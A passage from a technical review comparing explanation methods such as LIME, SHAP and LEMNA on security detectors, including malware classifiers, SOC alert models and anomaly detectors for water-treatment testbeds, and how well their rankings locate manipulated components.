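Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs. It also gives this detector the same explanation as one that reads only the second sensor, while marginal SHAP gives them opposite explanations. The two detectors would behave identically on every real record, so sharing an explanation is useful to a reader who wants to learn about the tank, but a drawback for one who wants to learn about the software. Conditional SHAP's estimates can also be wrong.

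The marginal version seems better for checking what a detector relies on. Conditional credits can help identify what information in the plant's data points to an alert, as long as nobody reads them as a list of the model's inputs.

Grouping the two sensors removes the conflict, because the pair gets a credit of 1 under either version. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues more generally for grouping. It proves that scores for single features fail even on some extremely simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and it gives a positive result for scores given to whole groups.

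### The early benchmark on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues ran the deletion test that counted against LEMNA as part of a wider comparison of six methods on four neural networks: two Android malware detectors, the PDF classifier and a system that finds vulnerabilities in source code. Of the six, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA used only the networks' outputs.

The other three methods used the networks' internals. Gradients measures how fast the score changes when each feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up those rates along a path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer. The table shows averages over the four systems.

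| Method | Score left after deletion (lower is better) | Overlap between runs (higher is better) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.873 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.772 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.867 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 0.612 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 0.757 |

The methods' results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On source code, LIME did as well as Integrated Gradients (0.571 against 0.574). On the Android detector that reads an app's raw instructions, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found features whose removal had much effect. Removing the features SHAP ranked highest left that detector's average score at 0.966.

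SHAP's top 50 features for that detector also overlapped by only 0.007 between runs, which is less than one feature in 50. This is probably partly due to the number of features. The apps had up to 520,000, and LIME, which did little better, used only 500 altered copies per explanation. More copies should make the lists steadier but would take more computation. But the PDF classifier had only 135 features, and LIME and SHAP still repeated only about four of their top ten from run to run. An analyst who reopened the same alert could see a largely different list.

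LIME and SHAP also failed on completeness in Warnecke's sense. For one harmless Android app, SHAP returned only zeros. A few features can make an app malicious, but many make it harmless, so deleting features from a harmless app rarely changes the model's verdict. Nearly all the altered copies then get the same label, which leaves LIME and SHAP with no differences to explain. In one of the Android datasets, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies labeled malicious, a share that was sometimes enough for a usable explanation. This would be a particular problem for a team trying to find out why a model had let something through.

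Warnecke and colleagues recommend against using LIME, SHAP and similar methods in security unless something else can make up for missing explanations. But a security team with a closed commercial detector can't use the alternatives. It also has to trust the supplier, since someone who controls a model can make its explanations misleading.

### Low weights that do not mean "unimportant"

Nadeem and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees on CTU-13, a public collection of network traffic from ordinary machines and machines infected with real malware. They explained the model's predictions for 140 connections: 50 correctly flagged, 50 correctly passed, 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks. LIME gave every feature a very low weight for almost all of them.

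Nadeem and colleagues say these low weights mean that LIME has little confidence about the prediction given its surroundings. They say an analyst would be wrong to conclude, as would be natural, that none of the features matters much and that similar connections should therefore get the same label. One likely reason for the low weights is that the output of a tree-based model changes in steps. If some steps near the connection go up and others go down, a linear fit can come out almost flat. A small change to the connection might then flip the verdict, contrary to the analyst's conclusion. Showing how good the linear fit is, as LIME's inventors suggested, would at least warn the analyst.

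SHAP did better in the same exercise. Its summary across many connections showed that the model relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the connection's start time. The start time should not matter, because it only records when someone collected the data. To check whether it affected the model's predictions, the researchers took a harmless connection that the model had classified as malicious with a probability of 65% and moved its start time four weeks earlier. The model then classified it as harmless with a probability of 94%.

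They also removed the start time and the source port, which in this dataset mostly reflected how the laboratory's virtual machines were set up, and retrained the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious and harmless traffic, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. The explanation had correctly described the original model's reliance on these features. Nadeem and colleagues count the change as an improvement because the higher accuracy would not have carried over to a real network.

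### Real alerts from a university SOC

Both of those comparisons used public datasets. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector with hand-written rules, produced the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network on a sample with equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts, and it made 15 errors in 4,000 test cases.

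They then explained 2,000 test cases with four methods. The new one, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the features.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is simpler) | Match with analysts' features (higher is closer) |
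| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.36 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.02 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.18 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT ranked first on every metric except complexity. Integrated Gradients, the most faithful method in Warnecke's benchmark, had the lowest faithfulness correlation here, although it ranked second on monotonicity. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but a team can't assume that a method that ranks well in a published comparison will suit its own detector.

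SHAP's low max-sensitivity may be consistent with its poor stability in the earlier benchmark. Kalakoti and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which doesn't sample subsets at random as KernelSHAP does, and they measured changes between neighbouring alerts rather than between repeated runs.

Faithfulness varied so much between alerts that the averages are a poor guide to any single one. The faithfulness correlation for Integrated Gradients had a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.38, so it was probably negative for many alerts. SHAP's correlation varied less, but it still had a standard deviation of 0.29 around a mean of 0.40.

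The complexity score is an entropy, which rises as credit spreads over more features. If the score uses natural logarithms, LIME's 3.03 corresponds to credit spread evenly over about 21 features, and DeepLIFT's 2.26 to about 10. An analyst who saw only LIME's top five features would miss much of the explanation.

The last column needs the most careful reading because it measures agreement with the analysts, not with the model. The SOC's analysts had named five features that they use to judge an alert, such as how many times a day the rule behind it fires. On average, DeepLIFT's top features included 3.4 of these five, and SHAP's included 2.4. Five features picked at random from the roughly 40 available would include fewer than one. Kalakoti and colleagues call this overlap "reliability" and take it as validation of the methods. But if the network had learned a shortcut like the start time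 in CTU-13, a faithful explanation would have scored badly.

Their second reliability measure, the share of total credit that goes to the analysts' features, is even harder to use. DeepLIFT's average was 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25. Positive and negative attributions can nearly cancel out, and dividing by a total close to zero produces very large values.

### When methods disagree

A team could run several methods and trust whatever they agree on, instead of choosing one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none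 compared the scores themselves, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are different quantities.

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement among six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, which had seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

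Measures of agreement should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. With seven features, any two lists of five must share at least three, and two random lists share about 71% on average. Nadeem and colleagues applied Krishna's approach to their 140 connections and found that LIME and SHAP disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features. If that figure counts features missing from the other list, as it seems to, the two methods shared a little over two of their top three. Random lists of three from 12 features would share fewer than one on average.

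Disagreement also doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because both can be right about different things. Suppose a detector's score rises by 2 for every degree of temperature and by 1 for every bar of pressure. In one alert, the temperature is 1 degree above its baseline and the pressure is 10 bar above. The gradient method ranks temperature first, because the score is more sensitive to it. SHAP ranks pressure first, because it contributed 10 to the score and temperature only 2.

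The difference between measuring sensitivity and estimating contributions probably explains part of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found between methods. Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, a variant that also measures sensitivity. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and both estimate contributions. Pairs with one method of each kind disagreed strongly.

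LIME and SHAP rankings often change from run to run. Different methods can also disagree widely on security data. Bhusal and colleagues explained a PDF malware classifier with eight methods and listed the top ten features for each. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave identical lists in the same order. The LIME and SHAP lists had three features in common. Occlusion, which replaces features with baseline values and records the change in output, shared no features with LIME or SHAP.

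When explanations conflict, people tend to choose between them by habit or by what looks right. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 people from universities and companies. In 86% of the responses, the participants either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A malware expert interviewed by Bhusal's team said they would use only the methods that ranked a particular image-position feature first. This favours explanations that fit the expert's beliefs, so the expert would reject a faithful explanation of a model that had learned something else.

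An example from Warnecke's benchmark shows how misleading that test can be. A network flagged code containing a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. LIME highlighted the command that causes the error by copying too much data, while Integrated Gradients highlighted an earlier command that only fills a block of memory. A programmer would prefer LIME's answer, but the network may well have reacted to the earlier command. Only a test on the network, such as deleting each command in turn, can show which explanation describes it better.

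Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and both describe the model incorrectly.

### What an exact attribution can't reveal

Better software could fix unstable sampling, but not the limits proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which apply even to attributions that are exactly correct by their own definition.

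The theorem concerns questions about how the model would behave if a feature changed, such as whether a lower temperature would lower the alert score. It covers every method that is both complete and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the background average. It is "linear" if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

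In an invented example, two detectors score equipment on temperature alone. The reading is 80 degrees and the baseline is 50, where both scores are 0.2. Detector A's score climbs steadily to 0.8 at 80 degrees and keeps climbing. Detector B's climbs to 0.9 at 70 degrees and then falls, passing 0.8 at 80. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both. Cooling the equipment by one degree would lower A's score and raise B's, but nobody could tell from the 0.6 which detector they had. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

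Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user choosing between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with the feature or that it falls. They judge any rule for choosing by how often it is right in the worst case under each hypothesis. A coin toss is right half the time under both, and no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a better combined result.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the background includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain curves like B's, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models. The proof is for continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It would not cover a yes-or-no feature such as "new country".

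In experiments on eight standard datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that the methods could also fail on average, not only in the worst case over all conceivable models. This addresses the objection that the worst case may not apply to the detector a plant has actually installed, which may behave quite smoothly. *Sum-of-Parts* raises a different objection, that simple scores unsurprisingly can't represent a highly non-linear model. That may be true, but people still draw conclusions the scores can't support. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

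The theorem doesn't contradict the claim made for SHAP, that its values divide the difference between the score and the background average among the features. But the values don't show how the score would change if the inputs changed. For that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly.

Checking which features would clear an alert if reset to normal can take very few model queries. In the login example, three queries, one for each feature, show that resetting either the failed logins or the new country would clear the alert at a threshold of 0.50. For the water-plant detector with 44 sensors and actuators, resetting each one in turn would take 44 queries per baseline, compared with about 1.7 million evaluations for KernelSHAP. Resetting one feature at a time fails when features are redundant, because the others keep the alert active. The software then has to reset them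 in pairs or larger groups.

### Shapley values and rules that guarantee an alarm

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from rules that guarantee a prediction. Each rule fixes some features at their current values, and the prediction then stays the same whatever values the other features take. A rule is irreducible if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is "relevant" if it appears in at least one irreducible rule and "irrelevant" otherwise.

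Exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones, and can even rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs, some yes-or-no functions produce such misrankings.

A small invented alarm shows how a relevant feature can get zero. A switch decides which of two sensors the alarm follows: sensor 1 when the switch is on, and sensor 2 when it is off. At the moment the switch is on and both sensors read high, so the alarm sounds. "Switch on and sensor 1 high" guarantees the alarm, and neither half is enough alone, so the switch is relevant. If all combinations are equally likely in the background, the Shapley values are:

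| Input | Shapley value |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor 1 | 0.375 |
| Sensor 2 | 0.125 |
| Switch | 0 |

Learning that the switch is on raises the expected score by 0.25 if we already know only that sensor 1 is high, and lowers it by 0.25 if we already know only that sensor 2 is high. It makes no difference in the remaining orders, so its average effect is zero. Sensor 2 gets some credit even though the alarm isn't following it.

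A defender of Shapley values could answer that zero is reasonable here, because turning the switch off would not stop the alarm. The dummy axiom assigns zero to features that never affect the score, but it also allows a zero for a feature that affects the score in other circumstances. Irreducible rules are also a strict standard for relevance, because they have to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that could never occur in a real plant.

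*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that attribution and relevancy may be different measures. It argues that some classifiers have features of "paramount importance" to a prediction with a Shapley value of zero, and that earlier researchers had promoted the values as a measure of influence. That is a fair criticism of how people describe Shapley values, but not of the arithmetic. An operator may see a zero beside the switch even when the alarm depends on it.

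The proofs establish that such functions exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are, so it is unclear how often this matters in practice. Detectors whose inputs include an operating mode, such as "manual" or "automatic", seem a natural place to look, because the mode often determines which other readings are relevant.

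## Do the rankings find the component that was attacked?

The rankings often miss the component that was attacked. In the largest test on industrial plants, the manipulated component ranked first in only 24% to 39% of the attacks that deep-learning detectors caught. Those figures come from the simplest method, which ranks components by the detector's own prediction errors. SHAP and similar methods did worse on average at the moment of the alarm. Reported results are better for newer methods, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

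### Why a faithful ranking can name the wrong part

A falsified tank level can make a controller start a pump, which then changes the flow downstream. In the invented example below, a detector forecasts each component's next reading from its recent ones. Each error is the squared difference between forecast and reading, and the detector raises an alarm when the errors total more than 5.

| Component | Error after 5 seconds | Error after 2 minutes |
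| --- | --- | --- |
| Level sensor (falsified) | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Pump | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Outflow sensor | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| **Total** | 4.2 | 5.9 |

The false level reading produces a large error at first, but the total error is still below the alarm threshold. Two minutes later, the level sensor's recent readings are all false, so the detector forecasts similar values and the sensor's error is small. The alarm now sounds, with the outflow sensor ranked first. That ranking is faithful, because the outflow sensor contributed most to the total, but an engineer who follows it will check the wrong sensor first.

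Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, describe a similar case at a water-treatment testbed. The attack raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16, which shut down the reverse-osmosis sequence. The error on AIT504 alone was too small to set off the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had drifted from their forecasts.

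Even with AIT504 at the top of the ranking, an engineer looking for the root cause would still have had to find out whether the sensor had failed or someone had falsified its readings, and in the second case, how they got in. The studies in this section use a narrower standard. The researchers know which component the attackers manipulated, and they count a ranking as good if it puts that component at or near the top.

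### A test on 156 manipulations

Fung and colleagues used attacks on three plants. SWaT and WADI are research testbeds in Singapore for water treatment and water distribution, respectively. SWaT has six stages and records 51 sensors and actuators every second. Its data cover seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The third plant was Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical process in which the researchers manipulated one sensor or actuator at a time by two to five standard deviations.

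The evaluation used 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from the simulator, counting each component separately when an attack changed several at once. Earlier evaluations were much smaller. One located the manipulated component in eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another used only two attacks.

The team trained five detectors on normal data. Three were neural networks (a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM) that forecast the plant's next state from the last 50 time steps. The other two, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that model each component separately.

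For each alarm, the simplest ranking sorted the components by prediction error, or "raw error". The researchers also adapted eight attribution methods to the neural networks, including LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and four methods that use gradients. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain a single output, so the researchers applied them to the forecast for the component with the largest error.

They first chose the best methods with an artificial test, in which they shifted one input in normal data by two standard deviations and made sure that nothing else caused an error. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best. A saliency map multiplies each input by the rate at which the total error changes with it. For the CNN on SWaT, saliency maps and SHAP each gave the shifted component an average rank of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for LEMNA and 16.4 for raw error. On actual attacks, the order was reversed and raw error did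 best.

### What the rankings found at the moment of the alarm

The next table shows how well raw error located the manipulated component when each detector first raised an alarm.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
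| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

AvgRank is a measure that Fung and colleagues introduced. It divides the manipulated component's place in the ranking by the number of components, then averages the result over all manipulations:

AvgRank = (1/A) Σ r_a / n_a

where A is the number of manipulations, r_a is the component's place and n_a is the number of components in that plant. With SWaT's 51 components, 0.187 corresponds to ninth or tenth place. A random order would score about 0.5.

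An average like this can hide large differences. In a plant with 50 components, ranking the attacked component first in three attacks and 37th in a fourth gives an AvgRank of 0.20, and so does ranking it tenth in all four. An operator with time to check three components would much prefer the first set of rankings. The GRU in the table has a better AvgRank than the CNN, although the CNN ranked the attacked component first more often.

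The statistical detectors caught many attacks but were poor at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because these detectors ignore the relationships between components. When a pump responds correctly to a false tank level, the pump looks as suspicious as the level.

The three best attribution methods from the artificial test all had a worse AvgRank than raw error.

| Ranking method | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
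| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.248 |

SHAP's disadvantage on the CNN is small, about two places in a list of 51. But the detector has to calculate the raw errors anyway, so ranking by them takes almost no extra computation, while SHAP needs many extra runs of the model.

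### The effect of timing

An alarm can come too early or too late for a good ranking. If it comes ten steps into an attack, the detector's last 50 steps of input are mostly normal. If it comes after several minutes, many of the readings reflect other components' reactions. The CNN's results, grouped by the delay between the start of the attack and the alarm, show how much this timing matters.

| Steps from attack to alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
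| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

SHAP and the saliency map did best in the middle group, but only 10 of the 103 manipulations fell into it. Raw error did best on late alarms, which is surprising if other components' reactions are the main problem. But the three groups contain different attacks, so they may differ in more than timing.

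To hold the attacks constant, Fung and colleagues recalculated every ranking with a 50-step window that began exactly when the attack did. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 on the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 on the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 on the LSTM. They conclude that attribution methods outperform raw error at this timing. LEMNA clearly does, but SHAP and saliency maps only roughly matched raw error. On the CNN, SHAP scored 0.167 and raw error 0.164.

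Operators in a live control room don't know when an attack began, so they can't choose this window when the alarm sounds. An engineer who investigates afterwards can try several starting points in the plant's data historian, the archive of its past readings. Fung and colleagues recommend this kind of use.

Such a search could also help with attacks that the detector missed. With the window placed at the start of the attack, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.106 for the manipulations that the CNN failed to detect, about the same as for those it caught. Raw error had an AvgRank of 0.334 on the missed manipulations. Because the detector raised no alarm for these, the engineer would need some other reason to look at that part of the archive.

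### Small changes, on/off valves and patient attackers

Manipulations ranged in size from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations, and every method tended to rank the attacked component nearer the top when the manipulation was larger. For the neural networks, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the size was between −0.34 and −0.61. Rankings therefore work best on large changes, which an operator is most likely to notice without them.

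The kind of component mattered too. These are the CNN's results with the window placed at the start of the attack:

| Ranking method | Sensors | Continuously adjustable actuators | On/off and similar actuators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

All four methods did poorly on actuators that switch between fixed states, such as a valve that is open or closed. Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods fail here because they treat the states as points on a continuous scale. All of SWaT's actuators have fixed states, so the two actuator columns cover different mixes of plants, which may explain part of the gap. The last column is still the relevant one for a waterworks. In SWaT, such pumps and valves make up 19 of the 44 components whose readings ever change.

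Attacks on several components at once were also harder to locate. LEMNA's AvgRank on the CNN was 0.070 for attacks on a single component and 0.252 for attacks on several.

An attacker can make the ranking worse by changing a sensor's value gradually. In the simulator, the researchers moved sensors to the same false value either at once or gradually, and compared results for the five sensors where all three networks detected every version. With the gradual change, the CNN took an average of 1,232 seconds to raise an alarm instead of 200. LEMNA's AvgRank at the alarm rose from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than a random order. The ranking by raw error worsened less, from 0.075 to 0.147. Five sensors are too few for a reliable estimate, but the manipulations in public datasets are mostly large and constant, so published results may be better than a plant would see against a careful intruder.

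### Combining several rankings

Since raw error does better on sensors and the attribution methods do better on adjustable actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They put the scores from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA on a common scale and added them up. For a sensor, the combined score is

s = s_error + s_saliency + s_LEMNA

and for an actuator it is

s = s_error + β (s_saliency + s_LEMNA)

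where β gives the attribution methods extra weight. On the CNN, the best values of β lay between 1.5 and 3.25. The combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most time steps, including when the researchers counted time from the alarm and assumed no knowledge of when the attack began. It did best with β = 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, which lets more of the attack into the window.

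Waiting half a minute seems reasonable for a diagnosis, but less so for an emergency shutdown. The researchers seem to have chosen β using the same attacks they used to measure the result, so that value may work less well on new attacks. Saliency maps also require the network's gradients, so they can't be used with closed commercial detectors.

### What seven practitioners thought of imperfect lists

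A list that sometimes omits the right component could still be useful. Fung and colleagues used e-mail and LinkedIn to recruit seven people with experience of industrial systems, and asked them about this. Most worked in security or engineering, and one supervised operators in a ground-control station for unmanned vehicles. Four had used anomaly detection based on machine learning.

The participants saw a sample alert from a SWaT attack, with components ranked by score. They then rated how useful such a list would be at different lengths and miss rates, from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). A miss means that the manipulated component isn't on the list. Miss rates are in brackets.

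| Components shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | | | 2.43 (0%) |

A hypothetical list of ten components with a 5% miss rate scored 4.29. The medium column roughly matches what the combined ranking achieved on SWaT with the LSTM, and a list of ten scored 2.86 there. The high column roughly matches raw error, and a list of ten scored 1.57. Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners would find their best method moderately useful, which is a 3 on the scale, but in the medium column only the list of 20 reached that score.

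The rating of 2.43 for all 34 components is odd, because a full list in order of score has the same ten components at the top. The participants may have valued having someone else decide where to stop, or imagined an unsorted list. One participant said too many false leads would take too much effort to investigate, while two others generally preferred more information.

Seven people are too few to tell us much about practitioners in general. If one person changes an answer by one point, the average moves by 0.14, which is the whole difference between the ratings for five and ten components in the last column. The participants also knew the miss rate of each list, which nobody would know for the next real attack. And they didn't diagnose anything, so their ratings are opinions about usefulness and can't show whether a list helps anyone find a fault sooner.

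### ShaTS and the value of larger groups

Some later methods are meant to locate attacks better by changing the unit of explanation. ShaTS treats all of a sensor's readings in a recording as one feature, and can also group readings by process stage or by moment in time. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested it on the 21 SWaT attacks that their detector caught. They report that ShaTS ranked an attacked component first in 14 attacks, while KernelSHAP, with its scores added up afterwards, did so in 6. Their attack-by-attack results seem to support 13 and 5, which is still a difference of eight.

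With scores for whole stages, ShaTS identified an attacked stage in 19 of the 21 cases and KernelSHAP in 8. This is an easier task because there are only six stages, but it could be enough to decide where to send an engineer. Grouping by moment showed which seconds of a recording had driven the alarm. Nine attacks started or ended in the test data, and in those cases the scores followed the boundary between normal and attacked readings.

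Ranking stages can be more useful than ranking individual components. One attack targeted a valve, MV504, that is not among the 51 recorded components, so no ranking of those components could have named it. When ShaTS scored components individually, it spread the attribution over several unrelated sensors. When it scored stages, it ranked reverse osmosis, the stage containing the valve, first with 31.6% of the attribution.

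The component with a high share of the credit isn't necessarily the one that was attacked. When the attackers manipulated pump P101 and a level sensor in another stage, ShaTS gave 88% of the credit to P102, a different pump in the same stage as P101. An operator would probably trust that ranking more than one that spread the credit thinly, and would inspect the wrong pump.

### Modelling pairs of components

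Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA pay too little attention to how sensors and actuators work together. Their method makes altered copies of the alert, as LIME does, and fits a factorization machine to them. This is a formula from recommendation systems that has a term for each pair of features:

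ŷ = b + Σ w_i x_i + Σ ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i x_j

The second sum runs over all pairs of components. Each component i has a weight w_i and a short list of numbers v_i, and multiplying two components' lists gives the strength of their joint effect, so the software doesn't have to fit a separate coefficient for every pair. A component's final score combines its own weight with its joint effects.

The results support only a narrow claim. Over all the detected SWaT attacks, the method's AvgRank was 0.34, worse than SHAP's 0.29 and LEMNA's 0.30 (lower is better). It did better on attacks that hit several components at once, though the detector had caught only eight of these. On those it scored 0.15, compared with 0.19 for SHAP and 0.20 for LEMNA, and it ranked an attacked component first in 25% of cases, compared with 10%. On WADI's single-component attacks, LEMNA had a slightly better AvgRank than the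 method (0.117 against 0.122), and SHAP ranked the right component first in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for the method in the better of two settings.

### Comparing an alarm with similar normal moments

The newest of these methods changes what the alert is compared with. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, aim to avoid impossible combinations of readings, as conditional SHAP does. To score a sensor, their software looks for the normal recordings that are most similar to the alert in all the *other* sensors. It then replaces only that sensor's readings with those from the similar recordings and measures how far the anomaly score falls:

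φ_j = (1/K) Σ [f(W) − f(W with sensor j taken from recording k)]

Here f(W) is the anomaly score for the alert's recording W, and K, the number of similar recordings, was 3 in the main tests. The software compresses each recording to a few numbers before looking for similar ones, because distances computed from thousands of raw readings are unreliable.

The method replaces one sensor at a time instead of computing Shapley values, so it can overlook redundant sensors. It may also struggle after a long delay, because once many sensors have reacted to an attack, there may be no normal recording that resembles their readings.

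Mishra and colleagues measured top-3 recall, the share of an attack's manipulated components that rank in the top three, averaged over attacks. On SWaT, the better of their two versions scored 0.537, compared with 0.393 for ShaTS and 0.055 for KernelSHAP. The score was higher for shorter recordings, at 0.592 with 5 time steps and 0.287 with 500.

The average does not show how many attacks were missed completely. In 14 of the 36 attacks, none of the manipulated components made the top three, and in at least 5 attacks none made the top ten. One of these was the attack on valve MV504, which could not be ranked because it was not recorded. Another was an attack on LIT101, the level sensor in the raw-water stage, which ShaTS had ranked first in its own test. An operator following the list would not know which attacks it had missed.

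Mishra and colleagues, one of whom works for the furnace company Paul Wurth, also tested the method on data from a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They write that process engineers confirmed it had identified the right sensor groups in "nearly all evaluated anomalies", but don't state how many anomalies or engineers were involved.

### Whether the results can be compared

All four studies used SWaT and tested SHAP, but they set up their tests very differently.

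| Study | Detector | Readings behind each ranking | SHAP's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fung and colleagues | Neural networks trained on normal data | The 50 steps before the alarm | AvgRank 0.19 to 0.22 over three plants |
| Franco de la Peña and colleagues | Classifier trained on labelled attacks | Average over the whole attack | First in 6 of 21 attacks |
| Avdalović and colleagues | LSTM trained on normal data | Average over the 50 steps after the alarm | AvgRank 0.29 on SWaT, first in 6% of cases |
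| Mishra and colleagues | Several networks trained on normal data | Recordings from known attacks | Top-3 recall 0.055 on SWaT |

AvgRank and top-3 recall can't be converted into each other, because AvgRank depends on every place in the list and top-3 recall only on the first three. The two studies that both use AvgRank are also hard to compare, because they took their rankings at different times, and timing alone more than halved LEMNA's score.

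KernelSHAP's top-three score of 0.055 is about what a random order of the 51 places would give (3/51, or 0.059). Its top-ten score of 0.138 is below the 0.196 expected from a random order. SHAP did much better than chance in the study by Fung and colleagues, so its settings in the later comparison may have been poor, and another method's large lead over it is weak evidence that the other method works well.

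In its own paper, ShaTS ranked an attacked component first in about two-thirds of cases, but its top-3 recall was only 0.393 in the test by Mishra and colleagues. One likely reason is that Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained their detector on labelled attacks and split the data into short segments, so the training data could contain an earlier part of the same attack. The detector would not have this advantage against a new kind of attack. ShaTS also met its one-second limit in most of its own tests, whereas Mishra and colleagues, using longer recordings and a different detector, needed about 22 seconds for it and for their own method.

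Neither Avdalović and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues report the most useful comparison, which is how a plain ranking by raw error would have done on their attacks. Such a ranking beat SHAP on all three neural networks at the moment of the alarm. (The ShaTS classifier returns a single probability, so it has no separate errors to rank.) Operators whose detector already lists its prediction errors therefore can't tell from these results whether either paper's method would locate an attack any better.

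## How do security analysts use them?

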